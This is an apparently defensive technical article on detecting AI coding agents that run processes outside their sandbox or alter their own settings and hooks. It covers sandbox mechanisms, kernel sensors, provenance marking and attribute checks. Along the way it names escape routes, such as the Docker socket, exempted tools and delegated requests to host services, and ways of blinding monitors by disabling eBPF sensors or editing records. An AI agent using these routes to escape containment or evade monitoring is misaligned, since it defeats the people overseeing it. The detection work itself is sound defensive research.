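# Detecting AI Agents That Run Code Outside Their Sandbox or Alter Their Own Program

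## What an agent's sandbox is and what counts as an anomaly

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that lets it run commands, edit files and use the network. A developer can describe a bug or a feature to a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and the agent reads the source code, changes it, runs the tests and reports the result. The agent often runs on the developer's own laptop, where it may be able to access passwords, keys and private code. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ship their agents with a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on the processes that the agent starts.

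Sandboxes can fail, and an agent can change the files that make up its own program. Either event may leave traces that a defender can record while the agent runs. But ordinary agent work leaves very similar traces, so detection has to begin with a fairly precise description of what an agent normally does.

### From the model's request to a running process

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's Codex agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to a server that runs the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call. A call to the shell tool contains a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before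 the final message.

The model acts on the machine only through other programs. A harness starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the test runner starts further programs. The operating system can track only these programs, and each one that is running is called a process. To open a file, contact a server or start another process, a process must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can refuse system calls and record them. On Linux, many monitoring tools record them with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel.

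Subprocesses are therefore normal, even ones that nobody has seen before. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, because test-driven work means writing programs and running them. A rule that fired whenever an agent started a shell would fire constantly during normal work, so the anomaly can only be in where a process runs or what rights it has.

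### What the sandbox limits, and by what means

A written profile specifies what an agent's processes may run, read, write and contact. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands in a local Codex session by default have no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. It then lets commands write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and reach only approved network hosts. Commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user denies access to specific paths. A command that opens a private key far from the project may therefore look alarming in a log but still be allowed by the profile.

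File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic argues that a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as keys if there were no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limits.

The restrictions must also apply to any process that a command starts. In Codex, Git, package managers and test runners inherit the boundaries of the command that launched them, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. A harness that only inspects a command's text cannot enforce restrictions on those processes. NVIDIA's team notes that an application can't monitor or control what happens after it passes control to a subprocess, whereas operating system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

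Landlock, one of several mechanisms that supply those controls, is a Linux feature that lets any process, even one without administrator rights, restrict itself. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that its rules cover file directories, network ports and, in recent versions, some special privileges. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and a process can add more but cannot remove any. However, Landlock does not govern files that a process opened before the restrictions took effect, and older kernels support fewer kinds of rule. Salaün sensibly advises developers to enforce whatever the running kernel supports, but the same profile can then impose different limits on two machines, so a defender cannot tell from the profile alone what the kernel enforces.

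System-call filters, known on Linux as seccomp, work at a lower level. At each system call, the kernel runs a small filter program that checks the call's number and arguments. Depending on the result, the kernel allows the call, logs and allows it, returns an error, hands the decision to a supervising program or kills the process. The filter cannot read data in memory that an argument points to, so it cannot tell one file path from another. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build one. On Linux, Codex combines such a filter with bubblewrap, a utility that gives a command its own restricted view of the filesystem. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, but the filter is optional.

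Seatbelt is the sandboxing framework built into macOS. On macOS, Codex starts each command under a Seatbelt profile that matches the user's chosen mode. Claude Code's default Seatbelt rules block network connections except the one to the sandbox's own proxy, which checks each requested host against a list.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network, while sharing the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel, so NVIDIA's team recommends virtualization to protect against kernel flaws. CrowdStrike combines these methods in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, where it puts each harness in a dedicated virtual machine, runs the agent's workload in containers inside it, and further confines the agent process with Landlock or Seatbelt.

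What an event at a sandbox boundary means depends on how strong the boundary is. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, presents a scale from a community project called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. Level 0 means no enforcement. At level 1 a process can ignore the restriction, at level 2 software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure it, at level 3 the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and at level 4 the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. The project inferred nearly all its product scores from documentation instead of hands-on tests, so the scores deserve little weight, but the scale itself is useful. If processes use a proxy only by convention, a direct connection may come from a badly written tool. The same connection from a process that should have no network device means that the boundary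 broke or that the process never started inside it.

### The parts that run outside on purpose

The program that sets up the sandbox often runs outside it. In CrowdStrike's design, an unsandboxed supervisor applies the restrictions before any of the agent's code runs, then enforces them and keeps records for the rest of the session.

Commercial coding agents leave much more outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes. The harness's built-in file tools, hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain events) and local MCP servers (helper programs that offer the model extra tools) all run outside it. Bolin describes the same arrangement in Codex, where the sandbox applies to the shell tool but MCP servers have to enforce their own safeguards. An unsandboxed process in an agent's lineage, the record of which process started which, is therefore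 not proof of an anomaly.

What counts as an anomaly also depends on configuration. Anthropic suggests that users who want one boundary around everything run all of Claude Code inside a container or similar wrapper. On such a machine, a hook with full access to the host would be an anomaly. But if a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs its commands without a sandbox, so every command on that machine looks like an escape even though no sandbox was running.

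An anomaly is a process or file change that is not expected for that part of the agent under the active configuration. It is a reason to investigate, and most of the investigation is working out what kind of event caused it.

### Refusals, exceptions and escapes

Logs often don't distinguish between three events at the sandbox boundary. The first is a refusal, in which a process tries something outside its profile and the sandbox stops it. On Linux, a refused write may appear as a "Read-only file system" error, a refused direct connection as "Network is unreachable", and a connection refused by the proxy as a 403 response. Legitimate work causes many refusals. Anthropic's troubleshooting notes include git merges that fail because they need to replace a protected file, and database drivers that cannot reach even an allowed host because they ignore the proxy. A refusal is evidence that the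 boundary held, but a long run of them may still deserve attention. CrowdStrike sends agents for review if they keep hitting their resource limits.

In an approved exception, the process has permission to run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask the harness to rerun it without one. Depending on the mode, a person or a separate classifier model decides whether to allow the retry, and in the most permissive mode it runs without a prompt. Users can also grant this permission without noticing, because a rule that allows a command also approves its unsandboxed retry. OpenAI (2026) describes standing rules in its internal use of Codex that let common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. "Approved" can therefore mean that someone reviewed the command just before it ran, or that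 a rule written months earlier allowed it.

An escape is an action on the agent's behalf that takes effect beyond the sandbox without authorization. CrowdStrike uses the word more broadly, for any of seven unauthorized behaviours, including credential theft, destructive commands and runaway spending. Some of those can happen entirely inside a sandbox and require different signals to detect. The definition says "on the agent's behalf" because a process other than the agent's own may carry out the action. For example, Anthropic cautions that access to the control socket of Docker, a common container system, effectively gives a sandboxed command access to the host. The resulting activity would appear under Docker's processes, not the agent's.

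An approved exception and an escape can look identical at the level of system calls, because both may appear as a descendant process of the harness running without the sandbox's restrictions. Defenders need the approval record to tell them apart, and they have to choose to collect it. Codex can export an event for each tool decision, showing whether the request was approved and whether a user or the configuration decided, but this export is off by default. CrowdStrike logs who gave the approval and when. OpenAI's security team uses alerts from monitoring software on the machine to learn that something unusual happened, and Codex logs to help explain why. An AI triage agent reads both, and the team uses its analysis to distinguish between expected behaviour, benign mistakes and cases that need escalation. OpenAI publishes no figures on how accurate this sorting is.

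Even with a complete approval record, it can be unclear whether an action was authorized. If a user exempts a tool from the sandbox and that tool acts on files in the working directory, the agent can write such a file and then run the tool on it with the user's full access. The user authorized the command, but probably not its effect. Anthropic recommends keeping exemptions narrow, which also makes the log easier to interpret.

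### Three meanings of self-modification

"Self-modification" can mean a change to the agent binary, to self-state or to model weights. The agent binary is the harness's executable file, including any script bundled with it. Legitimate updates regularly replace this file and can also change how the sandbox behaves. For example, Anthropic changed which of a repository's settings Claude Code applies between versions 2.1.282 and 2.1.285. A changed binary is suspicious only if it does not match a release from the vendor.

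Self-state is the stored settings, instructions and memory that shape an agent's later behaviour. It includes instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, lists of permitted commands, and hooks. NVIDIA's team considers write protection for these files mandatory because an altered instruction file gives an attacker lasting influence over the agent, and hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox. A change to self-state can therefore come before an escape. Codex keeps its own configuration folder read-only for sandboxed commands, even inside a writable workspace. Claude Code denies sandboxed writes to its settings files, and a user can lift that protection only by switching off filesystem isolation.

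These files still change in normal use. When a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code may save the choice as a rule in a settings file. On Linux, the sandbox creates empty read-only placeholders at protected paths where no file exists yet, and they remain if the session is killed before cleanup. A monitor watching those paths would report a new settings file even though nobody had changed a setting.

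It is not always obvious whether something belongs to the binary or to self-state. Codex ships with instructions for each model inside the program, but a user's configuration file can name a replacement. The built-in instructions are part of the binary, while the replacement is part of self-state. The configuration file also sets which server Codex contacts for its model, so a change to self-state could switch the agent to a different model.

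Detecting changes to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is a separate subject. When the model runs on a remote server, its weights are not on the agent's machine, so records of local processes and files cannot show a change to them.

### How to state a detector's accuracy

Suppose a defender runs a detector on 1,000 recorded agent sessions, of which 100 contain an escape and 900 are harmless. The detector flags 90 of the sessions with an escape and 45 of the harmless ones.

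- The true-positive rate is the share of real incidents that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of its alerts that are real incidents: 90 of 135, or about 67%.

All three figures depend on what the defender counted as an incident. Two teams would report different rates for the same detector on the same recordings if one counted refused attempts as incidents and the other counted only escapes. Precision also depends on the mix of sessions and falls steeply when real incidents are rare.

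## How process activity is recorded and traced back to the agent

A detector needs a record of what happened on the machine and a way to tell which events belong to the agent. Suppose the model sends the harness a request to run a project's tests. The harness writes the request to its own log and calls the kernel to create a new process. The kernel copies the harness's process (a fork), and the copy replaces its program with a shell (an exec). The shell starts a test runner in the same two steps. Every process has a process ID, and the kernel also stores the ID of its parent.

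A sensor is software that records such events. On Linux, it can attach an eBPF program to the point in the kernel where an exec takes place. When the test runner starts, the eBPF program writes the time, the runner's path, its process ID, its parent and the user account to a buffer. A collector outside the kernel reads the buffer and checks whether the parent belongs to a known agent. If it does, the collector stores an attributed record, which shows that Codex started a shell and the shell started the test runner under a particular user's account.

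A single request can produce many of these records. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a ten-second session, captured by the security company Sysdig, in which the agent went through its command loop five times. The developer saw one answer, but the session contained 64 program starts, or about 13 per loop. In a product announcement, Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, Sysdig reports about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Sysdig gives no method for that figure and sells a kernel sensor, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the harness's log clearly leaves out most of what runs.

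### What each source records

| Source | What it contains | What it lacks | Record or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's log | Model requests, tool calls, approvals, returned output | What a command's subprocesses do | Records |
| Linux audit | System calls that match an administrator's rules | The model's request | Records |
| eBPF tracing probes | Process, file and network events that the sensor's author selected | Any event without a probe | Usually only records |
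| Kernel security hooks | Attempts to open a file, start a program or make a connection | The model's request | Both |
| Endpoint Security (macOS) | Process and file events | The model's request | Both |
| Event tracing (Windows) | Process, network and other system events | The model's request | Records |

The harness's log records the reason for a command, but not what happens after another program takes over. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent under Langfuse, a tool that collects traces from AI applications. A script the agent wrote created a file, which a separate program on the same machine later read. The Langfuse trace did not record the second program. Langfuse can follow other components if a developer adds tracing code to each one, but nobody does that for a script the agent has just written.

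Sysdig's chief technology officer argues that a disagreement between the agent's account and the system's record is itself a detection. That seems right, but comparing the number of logged commands with the number of processes won't find the disagreement, because one command normally starts several processes. The mismatch worth investigating is a program start that can't be traced to any logged command.

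Linux audit, the kernel's built-in logging facility, can record activity but cannot block it. Cui and colleagues cite research on its overhead, which comes from switching between the kernel and a logging program and copying data from one to the other. At high event rates this slows collection, and later audit tools had to deal with lost events. Agents start programs in bursts, which makes their activity hard to record this way.

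An eBPF sensor can filter events inside the kernel and pass on only the useful ones. The placement of its probes determines what it records. Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, checks the result of each file operation and records only the successful ones. This prevents a failed read from creating a false link between a process and a file. But the record then contains no refused reads or writes, so a defender who wants to count them needs another source.

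Security hooks are points where the kernel checks whether an operation may go ahead. Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) explains that privileged users can attach eBPF programs to these hooks for both auditing and access control. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a return value of 0 normally allows the operation and an error value blocks it. For a program attached to one control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together, 0 instead blocks the operation and 1 allows it. A rule moved from one setting to the other without changing its return values would therefore allow operations it should block.

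Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes Vigil, a tool that combines tracing probes with security hooks. The probes follow the agent's processes, and the hooks block access to listed files, programs and network addresses before a process receives an open file or a connection.

Vigil needs a kernel start-up setting, written on its page as `lsm=bpf`. That setting replaces the kernel's whole list of security modules, so an administrator who copied it as written would switch off Landlock and any agent sandbox that relies on it, such as the one in CrowdStrike's design. Adding `bpf` to the existing list avoids this.

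On macOS, security products use Apple's Endpoint Security framework, which can notify a product of an event or hold certain operations until the product allows or denies them. On Windows, many products use event tracing. Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, logs process starts, network connections and, if an administrator enables it, each process's DNS lookups (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*).

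### Recognising the agent

A process table does not label anything as an AI agent. Hernández and Lo Prete found that three popular coding agents look different as processes:

- Claude Code runs as a program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime, at a path specific to the installation.
- Gemini CLI runs as a script under Node.js, so its process shows the same Node.js program that other software on the machine uses.
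- Codex CLI is a standalone program, written in Rust, with its own path.

A path is enough to recognise Codex, but a rule based on Node.js would also match a lot of ordinary software. Sysdig had to map each agent's installation separately. Vigil instead checks the short process name that Linux keeps, such as "claude" or "gemini", then follows that process's children, so it can ignore a Node.js process that belongs to a code editor. This works for a known agent running under its usual name, but not for a renamed copy or a new agent.

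Canale and Soulis studied this harder case on Windows: finding agents that employees run on company machines without approval. A detector can't reliably identify an agent just by looking for a program that keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs shell commands. For any agent, one can construct a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that uses only the process tree and the pattern of connections receives identical input for both, so it must either flag both and raise a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the agent. Ordinary software also comes close to being a twin. For example, installing a JavaScript package involves downloading files and running shell commands.

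The program Agent Detector also identifies the remote service a process connects to. Its catalogue covers 39 AI tools and has 184 entries for model services. One of its main rules flags a process that connects to a known model service and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. It also checks for local model servers, helper programs and settings that redirect an agent to another server. It runs once an hour, does not read prompts or file contents, and shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent.

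Canale and Soulis tested it with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which were exact twins. They ran each one five times on one laptop. The table shows the results from a standard user account. A case counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
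| Interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any process with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the real workstation, the broader rule flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop shell.

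Agent Detector's perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks. Zero false alarms in nine cases is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about one in three. Canale and Soulis also report that they corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing them fail on the same test cases. The detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of them every time.

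The test also scanned each agent seconds after it started, when it is easiest to detect. Many model services share network addresses with unrelated sites, so Agent Detector has to find the service's name in Windows' cache of recent lookups. In a separate test with four such services, the agents stayed connected for six minutes, but Agent Detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss such connections. When an agent connected only intermittently, 15 of 40 scans at random times detected it. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one behind an unlisted intermediary server, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop.

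A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so scan time is hardly the obstacle. For short-lived agents, Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, continuous recording with a rule that flags a process when it looks up a model service and then starts a shell. A defender who installed the agent already knows its path and account, and only has to keep track of everything it starts.

### From a process tree to a chain of causes

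The simplest method is to mark the harness's process and let each child inherit the mark. Vigil copies the mark to the child at every fork and removes it when a process exits, since Linux reuses process IDs and an old mark could otherwise apply to an unrelated program.

Canale and Soulis's tests showed that lineage can correctly trace a process to an agent, but that the link can be lost when an intermediate process exits. An AI coding agent was running their tests, and Agent Detector attributed a helper program from one test to that agent. The attribution was correct, because the coding agent was the program's ancestor, but it spoiled the experiment. They solved the problem by starting each test through a short-lived launcher. Once the launcher had exited, the test's processes had no living ancestor that led back to the coding agent.

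Work can also continue through a file. If an agent writes a script and another program runs it later, the two may never appear in the same process tree. Agent-Warden handles this by marking files as well as processes, according to four rules:

1. **Process creation:** a new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps the mark if it replaces its program.
2. **Writing:** when a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark.
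3. **Reading:** when an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. **Exit:** when a marked process exits, its parent receives the mark.

Cui and colleagues express these rules in Boolean algebra. If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, the new value of mark(*v*) is mark(*v*) OR mark(*u*), where 1 means marked and 0 unmarked. Because OR never turns a 1 into a 0, no event in the model removes a mark. A file's mark belongs to its inode, the kernel's entry for the file, so renaming the file does not remove the mark.

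Consider a script that an agent writes and a scheduler runs that night:

1. In the afternoon, the agent's shell writes `cleanup.sh`. The shell is a descendant of the agent, so it has a mark, and so does the file after the write.
2. The session ends and the agent's processes exit. The file keeps its mark.
3. At two in the morning, the scheduler starts a new shell for the job. Neither process descends from the agent, and neither has a mark. A sensor that follows only the process tree would find no connection.
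4. The new shell reads `cleanup.sh` and receives the file's mark.
5. The script starts a program that changes a settings file. The program inherits the mark, and the record now leads from the changed settings back through the script to the agent.
6. The new shell exits, and the exit rule marks the scheduler's process that started it.

Cui and colleagues deliberately made the last step, the exit rule, attribute more to the agent than the evidence supports. The rule assumes that a parent process may have used whatever its child read or produced. In their test, an independent monitoring script started a small program to read a marked file. The program passed the contents back to the script and exited. Agent-Warden does not track the channel between two such processes, so without the exit rule the chain would end with the small program, and the script's later write to a log would look unrelated.

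That assumption is often wrong. In the example, the scheduler did nothing with the script's contents, but if the mark reaches its main process, every later job inherits it, including an unrelated nightly backup. Under the reading rule, a developer's editor also receives a mark as soon as it opens a file that the agent wrote, and then passes the mark to every file it saves. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the over-attribution but did not measure how far marks spread on a machine in daily use. Until someone does, marks are better used to reconstruct a chain of events after an alert than to raise the alert.

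The overnight example also requires file marks to last longer than they did in Agent-Warden's test, where the second program read the file tens of seconds after the agent's work had ended. The marks exist only in memory and disappear after a reboot or when the kernel reclaims that memory for something else, so a mark from the afternoon might be gone by two in the morning. Agent-Warden also misses data that a program reads by mapping a file into memory, and requests made through io_uring, a Linux interface for queued input and output.

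Within those limits, the prototype reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs for each of two ways of storing the marks, on each of two machines. Cui and colleagues had designed that chain in advance, so the result shows that the rules work as written but doesn't show that they could reconstruct an unfamiliar incident.

In a test that repeated a cycle of starting programs and handling files 1,000 times, Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 1.1 percent to the running time on a fast desktop processor, which is within the variation between runs, and 3.5 percent on a slower ARM processor. These figures suggest that continuous recording slows programs only slightly, although the workload was synthetic.

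An Agent-Warden mark connects an event to the agent but not to a particular request. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model its own label and carries that label through processes, threads, files and network connections. An investigator could then trace the changed settings file to the model response that led to the script. Bao and colleagues report that earlier tools such as AgentSight fail when execution is delayed or moves to another process tree. They also report that AgentLoupe's average overhead is below 8 percent. Collecting the added detail reduces privacy, because AgentLoupe has to read the decrypted traffic between the agent and its model, which can include source code and other private data.

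### Keeping the sensor out of the agent's reach

Coding agents typically run with all the permissions of the user who started them. If the sensor runs under the same account, any of the agent's unsandboxed processes can stop it, edit its settings or delete its records. Hernández and Lo Prete conclude that monitoring must run at a level the agent cannot influence. They also apply this criticism to the agents' built-in sandboxes, but that goes too far, because the kernel enforces the limits on shell commands rather than the harness.

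The sensor should run as an administrator or a dedicated system account and promptly send its records to another machine. Agent Detector, for example, runs its scan as SYSTEM, the most privileged ordinary account on Windows, but records the user's acceptance of the notice under the user's own account. Any program running as that user can write the same kind of event. Canale and Soulis therefore advise that a central log accept scan results only if they come from SYSTEM. Their installer also recreates the report folder with new permissions, because an ordinary user could have created the folder first and kept control of it.

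A separate account offers no protection if the agent has administrator rights. Linux lets privileged users attach eBPF programs, and the same privileges can be enough to remove or replace them. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads Agent-Warden are all trustworthy. An attacker who controls any of these makes the process records, the marks and any blocking rules unreliable. A container does not help, because it shares the host's kernel.

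In *MITRE's New Framework*, Fuhriman (2026) reports that his company, Invary, found during security tests that malicious activity had gone unnoticed because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls. The kernel checks an eBPF program only when it loads it, and a valid signature on the program's file does not prove that the copy in memory is unchanged. Invary sells a product that verifies running kernels, and Fuhriman gives no details of the cases, but the weakness follows from how eBPF works.

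The proposed remedy is attestation, in which a machine gives another machine evidence of what it is running. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, released its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* in July as a draft for public comment, with Invary among the collaborators. According to the draft, most attestation checks a machine only when it boots and so misses later attacks on the kernel. The framework would continue the checks while the machine is running. For now, defenders can keep some evidence outside the kernel the agent runs on. For example, if the agent runs in a virtual machine, the host or a network gateway can record its connections even after the guest's kernel is compromised.

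A disabled sensor produces no alerts, so on a dashboard it looks the same as a working sensor that has found nothing. Agent Detector therefore writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, and includes a list of what the scan could not read. Canale and Soulis treat it as a signal when a machine sends no summary for more than a day. The machine may only have been switched off, so the defender should check other sources, such as login or network records, to see whether it was active.

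Operators can check a kernel sensor by starting a harmless test program at intervals and confirming that its record reaches the central log. This tests the whole chain, whereas the collector outside the kernel could go on sending a regular "still running" message after the eBPF program has stopped. Operators can also compare the sensor's records with the harness's existing log. If the log shows that the agent ran 40 shell commands in an hour and the sensor recorded no program starts, the sensor has failed or someone has switched it off.

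## Signals that a process is running outside the sandbox

A working sensor can list every process that descends from an agent, so the defender can check whether each one still has the restrictions the sandbox should impose. Linux stores most of these restrictions as process attributes. The basic check is to record the expected attributes when the sandbox starts its first command, then compare them with the attributes of every program that starts later.

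### The attributes to compare

| Attribute | What it determines | Can a sandboxed process weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which account's permissions apply | Not by starting a program, if the no-new-privileges bit is on |
| Capabilities | Which administrator powers the process holds | It can gain them, but only inside a new user namespace |
| No-new-privileges bit | Whether starting a program can add privileges | No |
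| System-call filters | Which requests the kernel accepts | No |
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network devices the process can see | Not without administrator rights over the target namespace |
| Control group | Which resource limits apply | Only with write access to the group's settings |
| Security label | Which rules of a system-wide security module apply | Depends on the module's policy |
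| Root filesystem | Which directory is the top of the file tree | Not beyond the files that its namespaces expose |

A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, such as mounted filesystems or network devices. Linux divides an administrator's rights into separate powers called capabilities.

Linux shows several of these values in a text file for each process, including the capability sets, the no-new-privileges bit and the number of system-call filters (*proc_pid_status(5)*). Arch Linux's copy of this manual page shows the file for an ordinary shell, with zeros for both the bit and the filters. A shell in a sandbox that uses both mechanisms would have a 1 for the bit and at least one filter. Cook added the bit to this file in a kernel change titled *proc* because observers could already check there whether a filter confined a process.

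A collector that opens the file after being notified that a program has started may be too late, because a short-lived program can exit first. An eBPF program can avoid this by copying the values inside the kernel as each program starts.

The expected values should come from a sandboxed command, not from the harness, which often runs outside the sandbox. The utility that builds the sandbox also starts without restrictions, so the comparison should begin with the program it launches. Codex builds a new sandbox for each command, so namespace IDs can change between commands even when the protection stays the same. It is therefore better to check whether a process shares a namespace with the host when it should have its own.

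A difference between a process's restrictions and its parent's matters only if the process is less restricted. For example, a browser that a test suite starts may add its own filters and namespaces, and a check that flags any difference would flag the browser even though it is more confined than its parent.

The capability fields are the hardest to interpret. Salaün explains that any process can normally create a user namespace without special rights, and that it then holds every capability inside that namespace. Its capability field can therefore go from empty to full without the process gaining administrator rights over the host. Recent versions of Landlock can also block a capability that the field still lists. A defender should read the field together with the process's user namespace, and not treat it as proof of what the process can do.

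The user field helps little on a developer's laptop, where the agent and the developer share an account. NVIDIA's team recommends running the development environment and everything it starts as a separate user where possible. A process descended from the agent but running under the developer's account would then stand out.

Landlock has no entry in the example status files, so a process could lack its Landlock restrictions and still pass a check based on those files. Landlock provides tracepoints, which are places in the kernel where a monitor can receive an event. Salaün suggests that an eBPF tool could combine these events into a live view of every active Landlock sandbox and its rules. The tracepoints are off by default, and such a tool would depend on internal kernel structures that can change between versions.

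### What a child process cannot undo

The check works because some restrictions pass permanently to every descendant of a process. The simplest is the no-new-privileges bit. Normally, starting a program can give a process more rights than its parent had. The `sudo` file, for example, carries a marker that makes the command run as the administrator. According to *No New Privileges Flag* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel ignores such markers once the bit is on. Children inherit the bit, it remains when a process replaces its program, and no process can turn it off.

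According to Linux kernel documentation, child processes also inherit their parent's system-call filters, and a process can add filters only to restrict itself further. To install a filter, a process must either set the no-new-privileges bit or hold an administrator capability. A process that has a filter but not the bit is therefore not necessarily anomalous, because a privileged container manager may have installed the filter.

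Landlock's restrictions are also permanent, but they may not cover the whole program. By default, they apply only to the thread (a single line of execution within a process) that requests them and to any children it starts later. Other threads in the same process remain unrestricted unless the developer uses a newer option that covers them all. A harness that mistakenly restricts only one thread could run one command inside the sandbox and the next outside it, even without an attack.

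The remaining attributes give somewhat weaker evidence. A system administrator or service manager can move a process to another control group for ordinary reasons, and a security module may change a process's label when the process starts a particular program. Joining an existing namespace requires administrator rights over it. An unprivileged sandbox lacks those rights over the host's namespaces, so a sandboxed process that rejoins them is strong evidence of a failure.

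The no-new-privileges bit limits only the privileges a process can gain by starting a program. A process that already has the right privileges can still switch to another user, and any process can receive an open file from another process. A check that runs only when a program starts would miss both. Defenders can catch more of these cases by repeating the comparison while a process runs, for example when it opens a file outside the project or makes a network connection.

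### Four processes and their verdicts

Suppose an agent's commands should run with the no-new-privileges bit set, one system-call filter and a private view of the filesystem. The sensor records four processes, all under the same user account and in the same control group.

| Process | Parent | No-new-privileges bit | Filters | Filesystem view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Test runner | Sandboxed shell | On | 1 | Private | Inside the sandbox |
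| Tool server for an issue tracker | Harness | Off | 0 | Host's | Expected, if the user had configured it before the session |
| Package upload | Harness | Off | 0 | Host's | Approved exception, if the log has a matching approval; otherwise an alert |
| Shell | Sandboxed test runner | Off | 0 | Host's | Immediate alert |

The last three processes have identical attributes. The harness started the tool server and the upload, and it was never inside the sandbox, so neither process has lost a restriction. The shell was started by a process that had the bit and the filter. A child process on Linux has no ordinary way to lose them, so either the record is wrong or something has broken the kernel's protection.

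An investigator should first rule out a recording error. Linux reuses process IDs, so the sensor may have linked the shell to the wrong parent. Storing each process's start time with its ID prevents this error. If the parent is correct, the investigator should treat the host as compromised and rely on records from outside its kernel.

Two rules work better than one that only looks for unrestricted descendants of the harness, because that rule would flag all three processes and leave an analyst to sort them out. The first of the two sends an urgent alert when the parent was sandboxed and the child is not. The second compares every unrestricted process that the harness started with the list of configured helpers and the approval log.

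### Programs that the harness starts outside the sandbox

Besides hooks and local tool servers, Anthropic names four other kinds of helper: plugin monitors, language servers (programs that analyse source code for an editor), the command that fills the status line, and a program that supplies an access key. All of them run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the hooks, tool servers and plugin monitors as separate processes, so the sensor will record them as unrestricted child processes of the harness.

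A defender should save the list of expected helpers before the session starts. If the agent adds a hook to a settings file, the current settings will list that hook as an expected helper, but comparing them with the saved copy would show that the hook is new.

Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run inside the harness's own process, without starting new ones. A University of Vermont guide confirms that the sandbox's file rules do not cover the built-in tool for reading files. The sandbox's list of network hosts does not limit the built-in web tool either. If the harness process opens a file that the sandbox forbids, the sandbox has not failed, but the access may have broken the harness's permission rules.

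Other unrestricted processes are approved retries or commands that the user has exempted. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes one setting that turns off unsandboxed retries and another that stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. With both on, any unrestricted command that doesn't match the list of exempt commands needs investigation.

Claude Code merges the sandbox-exempt commands in an organization's settings with those in each developer's own settings, and no option limits the list to the organization's entries. A central detector therefore needs a copy of the merged list from each machine.

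Standing approvals, which cover many later runs, make the log harder to match with processes. NVIDIA's team advises asking the user each time an action would break the isolation rules, because it does not consider standing approvals an adequate control. Asking each time would also give the detector one approval for each exception. However, users would see more prompts, and the team warns that users who see too many will approve risky actions without reading them.

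### When another service does the work

The attribute check misses a delegated escape, in which a trusted program outside the sandbox acts for the agent. A sandboxed script sends a request to a service such as a container manager, which starts a process on the host. The new process descends from the service, so it has no agent ancestor, and its attributes are normal for that service.

Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer, also lets Linux commands start Windows programs during normal use. It passes these requests to Windows through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Claude Code's sandbox blocks this channel, but a user can exempt a command that needs it. The Windows program then runs in Windows, where a sensor on the Linux side cannot record it.

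A delegated escape can still leave three records:

1. The sensor records that a sandboxed process connected to the service's socket.
2. The service's own log contains the request and the time it arrived.
3. The sensor records a new process with the service as its parent.

If the three events occur within a second, they are probably related. But on a busy machine, two programs may contact the service at almost the same time, and the times alone won't show which one caused the new process. When a program connects through a Unix socket, the service can get its process ID from the kernel. If the service logs that ID, the defender can link the new process to the agent with much more confidence. If the agent left a script for another program to run, the file marks in Agent-Warden may link the new process to the agent.

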